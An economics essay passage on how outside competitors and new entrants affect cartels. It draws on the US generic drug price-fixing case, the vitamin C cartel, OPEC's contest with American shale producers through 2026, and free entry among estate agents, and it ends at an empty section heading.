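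With umbrella claims, the two-firm cartel cannot survive, because it would also be liable for the 9 units that outsiders sell. The third firm can then either compete and earn nothing or join a three-firm cartel and expect to earn about 0.30. It joins, and the price rises to 1.14. Buyers' expected losses after compensation rise from 4.70 to 8.08, even though more buyers can claim.

The opposite can also happen. If the firms are somewhat less patient, the cartel in the same example sometimes stays the same size and charges a lower price. Averaged over all degrees of patience, however, the price still rises from 0.62 to 1.01. Napel and Welter also assume that the authorities are equally likely to catch a cartel of any size. If larger cartels are easier to detect, because more people know about them, umbrella claims look better as a deterrent. None of this affects the fairness argument for umbrella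 claims, which Napel and Welter do not dispute.

### Rivals that profit from the cartel

Outsiders weaken a cartel by taking its customers, but they also lose money when it collapses. The branded firm earned 800 before the cartel and 1,250 while it operated, so it would lose 450 if competition returned and has little reason to report the cartel or take it to court. In a case about cathode ray tubes that Hausfeld and Scher describe, the judge thought the defendants' competitors were no better placed to sue than their customers, because the conspiracy had helped the competitors. Even when customers win compensation under *Kone*, the cartel's members pay it and the outsiders keep their extra profit.

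Outsiders may also help keep the cartel going. By charging 45 instead of 40, the branded firm gave up ten sales, and some of those customers would have gone back to the cartel. Inderst and colleagues conclude that a cartel is more secure when outsiders raise their prices further. They also suggest that outsiders may use the cartel's price as a reference point for informal coordination.

Large outsiders have the most reason to leave the cartel some of its customers, because expanding would lower the price. Many small outsiders may together undermine the cartel, even though each would earn more if the cartel survived.

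## Do cartel prices attract entrants, and do entrants bring prices down?

In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed, entry broke up cartels more often than cheating did. This finding doesn't show whether entrants arrive quickly or lower prices much before a cartel ends. A cartel's lifespan doesn't show this either, because some cartels lasted on paper for many years with little lasting effect on the price.

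The causes of a breakdown are also hard to establish. Members may start a price war to punish a cheat and then go back to colluding, and while the price war lasts it looks much like a collapse. Histories of single cartels deal with this better than statistical studies of many. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They separated the cartels that antitrust action ended from those that died a "natural death", but counted defection, dissension and entry together as natural causes. The sample also omits any cartel that entrants broke up before an authority noticed it.

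A better test would follow entrants and prices across many markets, some with a cartel and some without. Starc and Wollmann ran such a test in *Does Entry Remedy Collusion?* (2025), using American generic drugs, the subject of the largest price-fixing case in US history.

### What a newcomer has to expect

Suppose a firm must spend £4 million to enter a market, and it values a pound a year from now at 90p. Under competition it would earn £300,000 a year. Those profits are worth £3 million today, so it stays out. If a cartel's high price would let it earn £600,000 a year, the profits are worth £6 million and it enters.

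That assumes it can start selling at once. If a yearly profit of π begins only after D years, its value today is

π × 0.9ᴰ/(1 − 0.9).

With £600,000 a year, a three-year wait reduces the value to about £4.4 million, which still covers the cost. A five-year wait reduces it to about £3.5 million, so the firm no longer enters. Delay therefore protects a cartel by making entrants arrive later and by deterring some firms from entering at all.

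The firm also has to predict the price after it enters. If its entry would make the cartel collapse, the firm would earn only £300,000 a year, however high the price had been before. In the first version of their working paper, Starc and Wollmann (2022) point out that a firm willing to enter on those terms would already have done so before the cartel formed. So a cartel mostly attracts firms that expect it to survive their entry.

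Some firms enter a market even though they expect established firms to cut prices in response. Civica Rx, a generic drug maker that a group of hospitals set up, told the *New York Times* in 2018 that it expected competitors to do this quickly when it entered a market, and to raise prices again if it left. Its owners buy drugs, so they could gain from the lower prices even if Civica itself earned little.

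Most formal models of cartels leave out entry, but in 2000 Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes simulated an industry whose firms differ in quality and can enter or leave. According to Starc and Wollmann's summary, collusion in the simulation was strongly linked to later entry. Entry varied with the state of the industry only when firms could collude. Real cartels don't always attract entrants, however. John Asker studied a ring of stamp dealers whose arrangement led them to overbid at auctions, which kept newcomers away.

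### How the generic drug cartel began

Generic drugs are copies of branded drugs that have lost their patent protection. Competition between generics typically brings the price down to about half that of the brand once a second one arrives, and to about a fifth once there are many.

In May 2019, 43 American states and territories filed a complaint alleging that generic drug manufacturers had conspired to raise prices. The complaint traces many of the increases to April 2013, when Teva, the world's largest generic manufacturer, hired a marketing executive to raise prices. She had previously bought generics for a large distributor and dealt with every major manufacturer. At Teva she rated each rival from −3 to 3 according to how well she knew its sales staff. She then looked for drugs with two to four producers and highly rated rivals.

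The executive's list was ready by late May. Teva raised prices on 3 July, and rivals raised theirs shortly before or after. She coordinated five main rounds of increases up to January 2015. Starc and Wollmann treat the complaint's account as accurate, although Teva was still contesting the case when they wrote their working paper.

A member had little chance of cheating unnoticed. When a customer asked a rival for a better offer, the rival would invent a supply problem or quote an inflated price. In 2013 another manufacturer, Glenmark, undercut Teva, apparently by mistake. The executive phoned Glenmark at once, and it withdrew its offer the next day.

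The members do not seem to have made a similar arrangement about entry. The complaint, at more than 500 pages, does not allege that the executive fixed prices with outsiders or that members agreed to stay out of each other's markets. People in the industry told Starc and Wollmann that such an agreement would have been too risky. At some firms different managers approve entry and pricing, so many more people would have had to know about the conspiracy.

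Cuddy, Porter and colleagues recount in *Entry Barriers, Personal Relationships, and Cartel Formation* that the investigation began in July 2014, when a Connecticut official read a newspaper article about rising generic drug prices and passed it to a colleague, who began issuing subpoenas. According to the complaint, news of the investigation stopped further price increases. It doesn't seem to have reversed the earlier ones.

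### Entrants applied early and arrived late

Starc and Wollmann compared 113 drugs whose prices the executive had allegedly fixed with other drugs that Teva made. Their sample covers 416 drugs in total from 2008 to 2019, counting each strength of a medicine separately.

Before the cartel, the cartelised drugs had average sales of about $12 million a year, compared with $27 million for the others, and slightly fewer producers (Starc and Wollmann 2024, online appendix). Comparing price levels alone would therefore be misleading, so Starc and Wollmann compared price changes over time. Prices in the two groups had moved together closely until Teva hired the executive. She had also chosen drugs mainly based on her friendships at rival firms, which had no obvious connection with future costs or demand.

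By the end of 2014, prices of the cartelised drugs had risen by about 50 per cent relative to the others. The estimate in the first working paper was 40 to 50 per cent. The number of prescriptions fell by about 15 per cent.

Before a firm can sell a generic, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its version is equivalent to the branded drug. Applications to make the cartelised drugs rose sharply in 2014, and the first working paper estimated that collusion increased applications by 30 to 40 per cent. Approvals did not rise until 2017. According to the published study, the approval process delayed most entrants by two to four years, and firms also needed time to prepare an application and set up production.

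Firms that already had an approval but had stopped making the drug could return without this wait. Few did, but the number jumped in the year after a cartel formed. This suggests that the new applicants came late because of the approval process, not because they were slow to notice the higher prices.

### Prices fell where outsiders arrived

Larger markets attract more entrants because approval costs a firm about the same however much it expects to sell. Only about 8 per cent of cartelised drugs with sales of around $1 million attracted any new applicants. The few with sales of more than $1 billion almost always did, and attracted three applicants on average.

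Prices in large and small cartelised markets rose to similar peaks. They then declined steadily in large markets but stayed high in small ones for the rest of the period, according to the American Economic Association's account of the published results, *Market entry as antidote to collusion* (2025).

The researchers also compared markets with and without entry. From their peak to the end of 2019, prices fell by an average of 39 per cent in cartelised markets with entrants and changed by no more than about 1 per cent in those without. This comparison is less reliable because firms choose which markets to enter, and the markets they choose may differ from the others in other ways. A market's size before the cartel is less likely to be related to other causes of later changes in its price.

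Prices in large markets may instead have fallen because cartel members feared that high prices for popular drugs would attract the authorities' attention. Starc and Wollmann cannot rule this out, but they found little sign of it. The drugs that prompted the investigation covered much the same range of market sizes as the rest of the sample. The complaint describes members deleting text messages when they learned of the investigation, but doesn't mention them cutting prices.

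The effect of entry on prices also depended on who entered. About a third of the entrants into cartelised markets were firms that already belonged to the cartel for other drugs. Prices stayed high where members made up most of the entrants and fell steeply where outsiders did. Entry was not random, so members may have tended to enter where the cartel was strongest anyway. But the cartel was clearly able to take in some newcomers, and an additional producer that joined it did little to lower prices for buyers.

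In a revised working paper from April 2023, Starc and Wollmann tested whether outsiders had gone along with the cartel. They calculated what each drug must have cost to make if everyone had colluded, and again if outsiders had simply charged whatever was most profitable for themselves given the cartel's prices. Under the correct assumption, the calculated costs should not jump when a cartel forms. The second assumption fit the data clearly better. The outsiders undercut the members but still had reason to charge more than they would have under full competition, as the Texas dairy did when it bid against the milk cartel.

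A similar test found that cartel members kept charging collusive prices after 2015, when they knew of the investigation, so there was little to lower prices in the markets without entrants.

### How much profit did the entrants take?

To estimate what would have happened without entry, Starc and Wollmann had to work out how much profit each firm could expect in a market with any given number of cartel members and outsiders. Because the cartel had raised prices for reasons unrelated to demand, they could measure buyers' sensitivity to price from the fall in sales that followed. They then inferred production costs from the prices firms had charged when they were competing.

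A firm considering entry compares the cost of getting in with the value of all its later profits:

V = δF(1)π(1) + δ²F(2)π(2) + …

Here δ is the weight the potential entrant gives to a dollar received one year later, and F(t) is the chance that it is selling by year t. Its expected profit in that year is π(t), given how many other entrants are likely to have arrived. It applies if V is at least the sunk cost of entry.

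Nobody observes that cost directly, but firms' decisions put limits on it. A firm that applies to enter a market where V is $5 million must have expected to pay at most $5 million, and a firm that stays out of a market where V would have been $3 million must have expected to pay more than $3 million. Combining such limits across markets gave an average of about $3.8 million in the 2023 revision, up from $3.2 million in the first version. Costs ranged from about $1.4 million for a simple tablet in one strength to $14.3 million for the most complicated products. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, had put the average at about $5 million, but he included injectable drugs, which cost more to set up.

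The model also implies profit margins close to those in Teva's accounts. It gives 19.7 per cent before the cartel and 39.6 per cent afterwards, while the accounts show 20.0 and 39.9 per cent. Starc and Wollmann admit that such a close match is partly luck.

They then removed from the model all 207 entrants that had applied after a cartel formed. The comparison suggests that entry lowered the industry's yearly profit by about $60 million, or 10 per cent, once the first newcomers arrived in the third year, and by $140 million, or 23 per cent, by the seventh. The original members did worse than these figures suggest, because the industry's total includes the entrants' profit. Entry cut the original members' profit by nearly half within seven years, according to the paper's detailed results, although its introduction puts the cut at three quarters.

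Even so, no cartel in the model became unstable. Every member still gained more by keeping to the agreement than by briefly undercutting the others and then facing competition, even if all the entrants arrived as early as possible. The result depends on how quickly members could respond to cheating. Starc and Wollmann assumed two weeks, which fits the Glenmark episode. If members had taken two months to respond, a few of the cartels would have failed under extreme conditions.

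### When entry helps to end a cartel

Entrants did more damage to the vitamin C cartel, one of several through which manufacturers fixed vitamin prices in the 1990s. In *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, Igami and Sugaya (2022) estimated whether each cartel's members gained by staying loyal to it. Members of the vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene cartels clearly gained until the authorities prosecuted them in 1999, but members of the vitamin C cartel probably no longer gained by 1995, when it collapsed.

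Vitamin C was the only one of the four to face growing outside competition. Starc and Wollmann note that a change in technology had unexpectedly helped the fringe suppliers. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course*, Sugaya says it would have been very difficult to bring all the new entrants into the agreement. Demand for vitamin C fell at the same time. Igami and Sugaya think the cartel might have survived either setback alone.

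A small calculation shows how that can happen. Let G be what a member gains at once by cheating, and let A be the amount by which its yearly profit in the cartel exceeds what it would earn under competition. Cheating costs the member A in every later year, so it stays loyal if

G ≤ A × δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose δ is 0.8, G is 12 and A is 6. The right-hand side is 24, so the member stays loyal. If outside supply reduces A by 2, the right-hand side falls to 16, and the member still stays loyal. A fall in demand that reduced A by 2 would have the same effect. If both happen, A is 2 and the right-hand side falls to 8, which is below G, so the member cheats.

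A member that cheats risks only its future profits, so one that expects outsiders to take much of the market next year may start cheating now, while its own sales are still healthy. Entry can therefore end a cartel before most of the entrants' output reaches the market, and an observer might well blame the collapse on cheating.

The number of cartel members also matters. In 2001 the German chemical company BASF merged with a Japanese pharmaceutical company. Igami and Sugaya suggest that if the merger had happened a few years earlier, the incentive to collude might have stayed strong enough to save the vitamin C cartel.

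Members of the drug cartels probably still had more to lose if their agreements collapsed than vitamin C producers did. The drug cartels had chosen markets with few producers, and even after entry their members earned far more by colluding than they would have by competing. Vitamin C producers faced a shrinking market and more competitors, so they had less reason to protect their agreement.

### The cost of waiting

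In Starc and Wollmann's simulations, entrants began to sell an average of about 5.2 years after the cartel formed, and none began in the first two years. They estimate that buyers overpaid by $787 million in 2013, $1.4 billion in 2014 and $1.5 billion in 2015, before almost any of the new applicants could sell.

The 2023 revision compares the effects of making entry cheaper and making it faster. The table shows buyers' gain from each change as the sum of money that would be worth as much to them.

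| Change | Additional entrants | Gain to buyers | Fall in industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry costs $600,000 less | 90 | $179 million | $297 million |
| Entry takes one year less | 36 | $559 million | $339 million |
| Entry takes two years less | 60 | $1,339 million | $718 million |

Lower costs attract more entrants than shorter delays do, but they benefit buyers far less. The additional firms still wait about five years, and those kept out only by the last $600,000 tend to enter markets with little profit to compete away. A shorter delay brings forward every entrant, including those that would have come anyway. In the published study, the gain from saving one to two years is slightly larger, at $612 million to $1.5 billion. These figures exclude any cost to the FDA of working faster.

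If the drug cartels had lasted only about five years, the average in Levenstein and Suslow's survey, they would have ended at about the time the average new applicant made its first sale. Entrants in other industries don't have to wait for drug approval, but they also need time to build factories, win customers or develop a product, and some need less than others. American shale oil producers, for example, can respond to a high price much faster than companies that develop large offshore fields.

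## How far has American shale oil weakened OPEC?

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), founded in 1960, sets limits on its members' oil output. It is probably the best-known cartel, though economists disagree about how much its members cooperate. Some think most of the restraint on output comes from Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, acting alone or with a few neighbours.

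In the 2010s OPEC faced a new group of outsiders, American companies that had learned to extract oil from shale, a rock too dense for oil to flow through unaided. They drill sideways along the rock and crack it by pumping in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure, a method called fracking. American crude output rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 8.5 million in 2014, according to Behar and Ritz's *OPEC vs US shale* (2016). By 2025 it had reached 13.7 million, according to US Energy Information Administration (EIA) data reported in Enerdata's *US crude oil production set to reach record 13.8 mb/d in 2026* (2026).

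### Oil within a year

New producers of generic drugs took about five years to make their first sale, and conventional oil companies take longer. In *A World Equilibrium Model of the Oil Market*, Bornstein, Krusell and Rebelo (2017) used records of about 14,000 oil fields and found that the average time between investment and production was twelve years for conventional oil and one year for fracking. Fracking companies can also adjust the output of existing fields more cheaply, because their operating costs rise much less steeply when they pump faster.

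A company planning a conventional field therefore has to guess whether OPEC will still be supporting the price in twelve years. A shale company needs a good price for only a few years, and it can often sell some of its oil in advance at a fixed price. Many companies also produced shale oil, most of them too small to affect the world price, so they came close to the competitive fringe described in textbooks.

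Shale companies can cut back quickly too. Behar and Ritz cite estimates that in 2014 running an existing shale well cost less than $15 a barrel, keeping up a field's output by drilling new wells cost $50 to $70, and starting from nothing cost $60 to $90. If the price drops to $45, existing wells keep producing but new drilling mostly stops, and output soon falls because shale wells run down fast. The owner of a conventional field has already paid for most of it and would keep pumping for years.

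### Accommodate or squeeze

OPEC can accommodate shale companies by keeping the price fairly high and letting them sell, or squeeze them out by producing so much that the price falls to their cost of production. Behar and Ritz compare OPEC's profits under the two strategies.

Suppose buyers want (a − P)/b barrels at price P, and each barrel costs OPEC c. Shale companies can supply K barrels at a cost of g each. All other producers outside OPEC supply L barrels at lower cost.

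If OPEC accommodates shale, its residual demand is (a − P)/b − K − L. A fully disciplined cartel would choose the price that earns the most from those sales. Behar and Ritz allow for weaker discipline with a number λ, which is 1 for a perfect cartel and close to 0 for a group that can hardly raise the price at all. OPEC's profit is then

A = (λ/b) × [(a − c − b(K + L))/(1 + λ)]².

If OPEC squeezes, the price is g and the shale companies sell nothing. OPEC earns g − c on each barrel, and its profit is

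S = (1/b) × (a − g − bL) × (g − c).

The second formula contains neither K nor λ, because how much shale companies could have produced doesn't matter once they have stopped producing, and OPEC needs no discipline to keep output high.

In one of the paper's examples, a is 250, b is 1, shale costs 50 a barrel, and OPEC is a perfect cartel with no costs and no rivals besides shale.

| Shale capacity | Price if OPEC accommodates | OPEC's profit if it accommodates | OPEC's profit if it squeezes |
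|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 15,625 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 115 | 13,225 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 80 | 85 | 7,225 | 10,000 |

As shale capacity grows from 0 to 50, OPEC gradually cuts its output and the price slowly falls from 125 to 100. Just beyond 50, OPEC does better by doubling its output from 100 to 200, and the price halves. A small increase in outside supply can therefore make the price crash.

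With shale capacity at 80, OPEC earns 10,000 from the price war, which is less than the 15,625 it once earned but more than the 7,225 it would earn by accommodating shale. Unlike in the usual account of predation, the price war is worthwhile even if OPEC never raises the price again. It couldn't raise the price much anyway without bringing the shale companies back.

The cartel we met earlier, with costs of 40 a unit, did better to leave its higher-cost rivals in the market. Those rivals sold only 22.5 units, so there was little to gain by removing them. The general rule in Behar and Ritz's model is that OPEC should squeeze if K is greater than

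(1/b) × [(a − c) − (1 + λ)√((a − g − bL)(g − c)/λ)] − L.

Besides a larger shale industry, four conditions make a squeeze more attractive to OPEC. Weaker discipline among its members reduces what OPEC can earn by accommodating shale. Lower demand reduces OPEC's profit under either strategy, but the loss is greater under accommodation because the price falls as well as sales. More supply from other outsiders has the same effect. Higher shale costs favour a squeeze because the price doesn't have to fall so far.

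### What the model implies for 2014

Behar and Ritz fitted the model to the second quarter of 2014, when oil cost about $106 a barrel. They set OPEC's cost at $10 and shale's at $85, and chose λ = 0.36 to match OPEC's actual output after allowing for oil that went into storage. With those values, OPEC would have made about $3.2 billion a day by accommodating shale and $3.0 billion by squeezing it out. It was therefore right to accommodate, but not by much. Any one of these changes would have tipped the balance:

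| | Value in 2014 | Value at which a squeeze pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shale capacity (million barrels a day) | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| OPEC's pricing power, λ | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Demand at any given price (million barrels a day) | – | 3.4 lower |
| Other outside capacity (million barrels a day) | 55.0 | 58.4 |
| Shale cost per barrel | $85 | $92 |

An extra barrel of shale capacity gives OPEC more reason to start a squeeze than an extra barrel from, say, Brazil, because a price of $85 would drive out the shale but not the Brazilian oil.

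Several of these conditions shifted in favor of a squeeze during 2014. Demand fell short of forecasts, American output was about 750,000 barrels a day higher than the EIA had predicted in early 2013, and OPEC's meetings had become less productive. In November, OPEC decided not to cut output, although the price was already falling.

This doesn't prove that OPEC was trying to drive out shale. Behar and Ritz started from the switch and looked for values that would make it profitable, and they don't claim that profit was the most likely motive. Saudi Arabia's oil minister said publicly that his country had not declared war on shale. He also said that low-cost producers deserved their market share, and for a company with costs of $85 a barrel, acting on that view would have had much the same effect as a war on shale.

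### Shale companies survived by cutting costs

The oil price fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to an average of $50 in 2015. OPEC's output rose by about 1.25 million barrels a day in 2015 and by roughly another million in 2016. By late 2016 shale output was only about 16 per cent below its early-2015 peak, whereas in the simplest version of the model it would have fallen to zero.

The model treats shale's cost as fixed, but the price war helped to bring that cost down. Companies concentrated on their best sites and drilled more efficiently, and the break-even price of a typical new well fell by almost half between 2014 and 2016, to about $40 a barrel. Some companies had already sold their oil in advance at higher prices, and others found new ways to borrow.

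A squeeze is much less profitable when shale costs less to produce. At a shale cost of $85 a barrel, OPEC could have driven shale out while still making $75 on each barrel of its own. At $40, it would have made only $30. Behar and Ritz calculate that even a fall from $85 to $78 would have raised the shale capacity needed to make a squeeze worthwhile from 5.5 to 7 million barrels a day.

They also consider a partial squeeze, in which a price of $56 drives out only the more expensive half of the shale industry. This is profitable only if OPEC's pricing power is very weak, with λ at about 0.16. But if OPEC were that weak, it could raise the price by only $4 by accommodating shale instead, so shale's costs would more or less set the world price under either strategy.

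OPEC's price war also hurt outsiders other than shale companies. International oil companies laid off staff and postponed conventional projects, so some of the supply that the price war prevented would have come from those projects years later.

### How much cheaper did oil become?

Bornstein and colleagues estimated a model of the world economy in which OPEC acts as a cartel and all other producers form a competitive fringe. They conclude that fracking greatly lowers oil prices in the long run, mainly because it weakens OPEC's power over the price. Prices also become steadier, since fracking companies can adjust more quickly when demand changes.

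In the model, OPEC keeps nearly all of its market share by producing more. Its share has also been fairly stable in the actual data, with fracking mostly displacing conventional producers outside OPEC. But OPEC had to accept a lower price to keep that share, so a stable share doesn't mean that shale left its power intact.

The size of the effect is harder to measure. *The Shale Revolution and the Dynamics of the Oil Market* (Balke, Jin and Yücel, 2020), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates that oil would have cost about 36 per cent more in 2018 without the fall in shale costs, which means that shale made oil about a quarter cheaper. It also estimates that shale reduces the volatility of oil prices by more than half in the long run.

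In the European Central Bank paper *Much Ado About Nothing?*, Foroni and Stracca (2019) found that world oil output responds very little in the short run when demand pushes up the price, and that the shale boom had done little to change this.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In 2014, shale supplied about 4 million of the roughly 92 million barrels of oil the world used each day. If a 10 per cent price rise made shale companies raise output by 5 per cent within a few months, world supply would grow by only 0.2 per cent. That would barely change estimates of how much world supply responds to price. But growth of several million barrels a day over a decade can still lower the price a good deal. So shale may have limited how long OPEC can keep the price high, even if it does little to prevent a sudden jump.

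Some of the fall in price also has nothing to do with OPEC's power, because new supply would make oil cheaper even without a cartel. Bornstein and colleagues assume that OPEC's members act together and can commit themselves to a long-term plan, but they admit that OPEC would be tempted to break it. OPEC could announce high future output to discourage outsiders from investing, then produce less once they had stayed away. Many of the studies that Behar and Ritz review suggest that OPEC is a looser group, in which case it had less power to lose to shale.

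### OPEC enlarges

OPEC gave up the price war in November 2016 and agreed to cut output by about 1.2 million barrels a day. In December, Russia and ten other countries outside OPEC agreed to cut about 560,000 more. The enlarged group, which became known as OPEC+, accounted for more than half of the world's crude oil.

The agreement brought some supply from outside the cartel (L in Behar and Ritz's model) into it. That gave OPEC+ more power over the price than OPEC had alone, but it also had to get more members to comply. Russia's oil comes from several companies with their own interests. The agreement did not limit the shale companies, which expanded under the higher price. American output rose from under 9 million barrels a day in 2016 to over 12 million in 2019.

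The alliance broke down briefly in March 2020, when the Covid pandemic was destroying demand and Russia refused to make the further cuts that Saudi Arabia wanted. Saudi Arabia then raised output and cut prices. In April the group agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day, the largest cut in its history, but storage was filling up so fast that the price of one American oil contract briefly fell below zero. American output dropped by about 3 million barrels a day between March and May. The pandemic caused most of the collapse, so 2020 is weak evidence on whether a price war alone could defeat shale, but it does show how quickly American producers cut back when they lose money.

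### The shale executive and OPEC

Governments can agree openly to limit their output, but American companies that did so would usually break antitrust law. In 2020 two shale companies, Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy, asked the Texas oil regulator to order statewide cuts. The regulator had limited output for decades before the 1970s, but this time it declined.

In May 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust authority, reviewed Pioneer's sale to ExxonMobil. It alleged that Scott Sheffield, Pioneer's founder and former chief executive, had tried to coordinate output with other American producers and with OPEC, citing hundreds of text messages to OPEC representatives and officials. Sheffield denied wrongdoing. The FTC allowed the sale on condition that he did not join ExxonMobil's board.

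The FTC, under new leadership, set that order aside in July 2025. It concluded that the original complaint had not explained how putting one person on the board would make the merger itself anticompetitive. No court has tested the allegation that he tried to coordinate output, so it is weak evidence that shale companies colluded with OPEC. They did have a motive, since outsiders profit from a cartel's high price.

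Shale companies could also hold back production without any agreement. After 2020 many investors wanted dividends more than growth, and mergers left fewer, larger companies, which had more reason to worry about pushing the price down. By the mid-2020s the shale industry was therefore probably less like a textbook competitive fringe than it had been in 2014.

### A second attempt to regain market share

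From 2022, OPEC+ made a series of deep production cuts to support the oil price, while output grew in the United States, Brazil and Guyana. In April 2025, eight of its members began to reverse 2.2 million barrels a day of these cuts, and they finished in September, a year ahead of schedule. Some were clearly trying to win back customers, but Saudi Arabia was also losing patience with members that produced more than their quotas, such as Kazakhstan and Iraq. Cheating and outside competition may both have contributed. In Behar and Ritz's model, each makes it more attractive for OPEC to squeeze rivals by raising output.

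Oil prices fell in 2025, but American output still set an annual record. The EIA attributed the growth to better drilling productivity, according to ANI's *US Crude Oil Production Hits Record 13.6M bpd* (2026), whose headline uses an earlier estimate of that year's output. Almost half of the country's oil came from the Permian Basin, a shale region in Texas and New Mexico. One year is too short to judge the new policy, particularly as war interrupted it soon afterwards.

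### War with Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The war slowed tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day. According to ABC News' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026), the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, has since ranged between $72 and $114 a barrel. It was $90.84 on 27 November.

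These prices don't mean that OPEC has recovered its power. The Straits Times' *OPEC+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call* (2026) reports that most Gulf members were still pumping well below their targets in November because of the war. They couldn't export enough to reach their quotas, so the quotas weren't limiting their output.

High prices have given American companies a reason to drill, and the EIA's weekly estimates of US output have repeatedly set records. The latest record was 14.088 million barrels a day in the week to 27 November, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026). After nine months of war, that is only about 0.4 million more than the 2025 average, and some of the increase would probably have come anyway. The increase is tiny compared with the flow through Hormuz. Even a fringe that can bring new wells into production within a year could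 not replace that much oil, which fits Foroni and Stracca's finding about the short run.

Oil prices had fallen from their October level by late November. On 4 December Brent was in the low $90s, and EconoTimes' *Oil Prices Slip as U.S. Output and Crude Stocks Add to Surplus* (2026) cited record American output, but also Gulf exports recovering faster than demand. If the price falls further as the strait reopens, returning Gulf oil will probably cause more of the fall than shale will.

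### Members become outsiders

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, after decades as a member. It had spent heavily on new capacity and was arguing with Saudi Arabia over the size of its quota as early as 2021. That capacity, and perhaps the war, had more to do with its exit than shale companies did, although years of giving up sales to American producers probably made its quota harder to accept. The exit affects the cartel much as a large new entrant would, because the UAE can sell as much as it likes once its exports recover.

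Iraq may follow. It wants its quota raised to 5.9 million barrels a day, according to Reuters' *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026). OPEC+ had planned to base its 2027 targets on a review of members' capacity, which put Iraq's at only 4.9 million. Iraq disputed that figure, and the meeting of 29 November ended without a decision on the review, according to Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler's *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (2026). Delegates said existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter of 2027, and the group plans to set later ones by the end of June.

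American officials urged Iraq's prime minister during the summer to consider leaving OPEC, and they have pressed Venezuela to do the same, according to Ya Libnan's *Iraq considering suspending OPEC membership* (2026). Iraq's oil ministry has since denied that the country plans to suspend its membership or withdraw, according to Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026). If Iraq did leave, OPEC would have lost two members in a year. Their combined capacity is about twice what American shale companies produced when the 2014 price war began.

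## Can a cartel absorb newcomers?

A newcomer that joins a cartel has no reason to undercut it. OPEC responded to outside supply in 2016 by bringing Russia and ten other countries into its agreement, and some of the firms that entered cartelised drug markets already belonged to the cartel for other drugs. Members can admit a newcomer and give it a share of sales, buy it out, or pay it to sell less. All three cost them money, and the amount depends heavily on how many more newcomers are coming.

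### Sharing the profit among more members

Suppose a cartel earns 100 a year before fixed costs, and each member spends 10 a year on premises and staff no matter how much it sells. If n members share the earnings equally, each keeps 100/n − 10.

| Members | Profit per member | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If anyone may join the cartel, firms keep arriving until there are ten, when none makes a profit and an eleventh would lose money. Buyers gain nothing from the eight additional firms, because the cartel still charges the same price. The cartel's former profit of 80 now pays for the additional firms' premises and staff.

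Entry may stop sooner if a larger membership makes cheating more tempting. Suppose members value a pound next year at 90p. A cheat can take all the business for one year, after which the cartel collapses and profits disappear. The cheat therefore earns 90 after the fixed cost. With five members, a loyal member earns 10 a year, which is worth 100 today. With six, a loyal member earns 6.7 a year, which is worth 67, less than the gain from cheating, so a sixth member would bring the cartel down. A firm that foresees this stays out, and the five members together keep 50 a year, half of the original 100. Entry can use up the whole profit only if the cartel can keep its price up however many suppliers there are.

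American estate agents came close to that situation. They typically charged 6 per cent of the sale price, although a $200,000 house probably doesn't take twice as much work to sell as a $100,000 one. Autor (2016), in *Lecture Note 9 — Applied Competitive Analysis*, finds this uniform rate hard to explain without collusion. A shared database lists the commission on every sale, so agents can spot discounters and may penalise them, but becoming an agent is fairly easy.

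In *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?*, Hsieh and Moretti (2003) found that when land in a city became more expensive, more people worked as estate agents and each sold fewer houses per hour. The typical agent's real wage stayed the same. Hsieh's slides on the research, *The Tragedy of the Commission*, compare two cities. The last column below is the commission implied by the other two at 6 per cent, before agents split it or pay their expenses.

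| | House price | Houses sold per agent | Commission per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 1980 | $100,000 | 6 | $36,000 |
| Boston, 1990 | $200,000 | 3.3 | $39,600 |
| Minneapolis, 1980 | $100,000 | 7 | $42,000 |
| Minneapolis, 1990 | $100,000 | 6.6 | $39,600 |

By 1990 a house in Boston cost twice as much as one in Minneapolis, but estate agents in the two cities earned the same amount. Agents with few houses to sell spent more of their time looking for clients, by cold calling or giving away notepads and pumpkins. Hsieh uses Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark for an efficient city and estimates the waste in 1990 at $8.2 billion, about half of what all American estate agents earned.

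Hsieh and Moretti could not completely rule out that agents in expensive cities provided a better service. But buyers there spent only slightly longer searching, and houses sold faster, so a sale doesn't seem to have required much more work. Barwick and Pathak (2015) reached a similar conclusion for Greater Boston in *The Costs of Free Entry*. In their simulation, halving the commission raised the number of houses each agent sold by 73 per cent and benefited consumers by about $2 billion.

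In principle, entry could stop before it uses up all the gains. Autor points out that newcomers give up other work, and that attracting more of them requires drawing in people with better alternatives. Established real estate agents can then keep earning more than they would elsewhere. Hsieh and Moretti's finding on wages suggests that little of this advantage survived in practice.

These studies describe the market before the National Association of Realtors, the real estate agents' trade body, reached a legal settlement over commissions. The settlement prompted *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2024), which models the effects of lower commission rates. The earlier studies also concern an industry where nobody decided whether to admit newcomers, whereas most cartels can at least try to control who joins.

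### Agreeing on a newcomer's share

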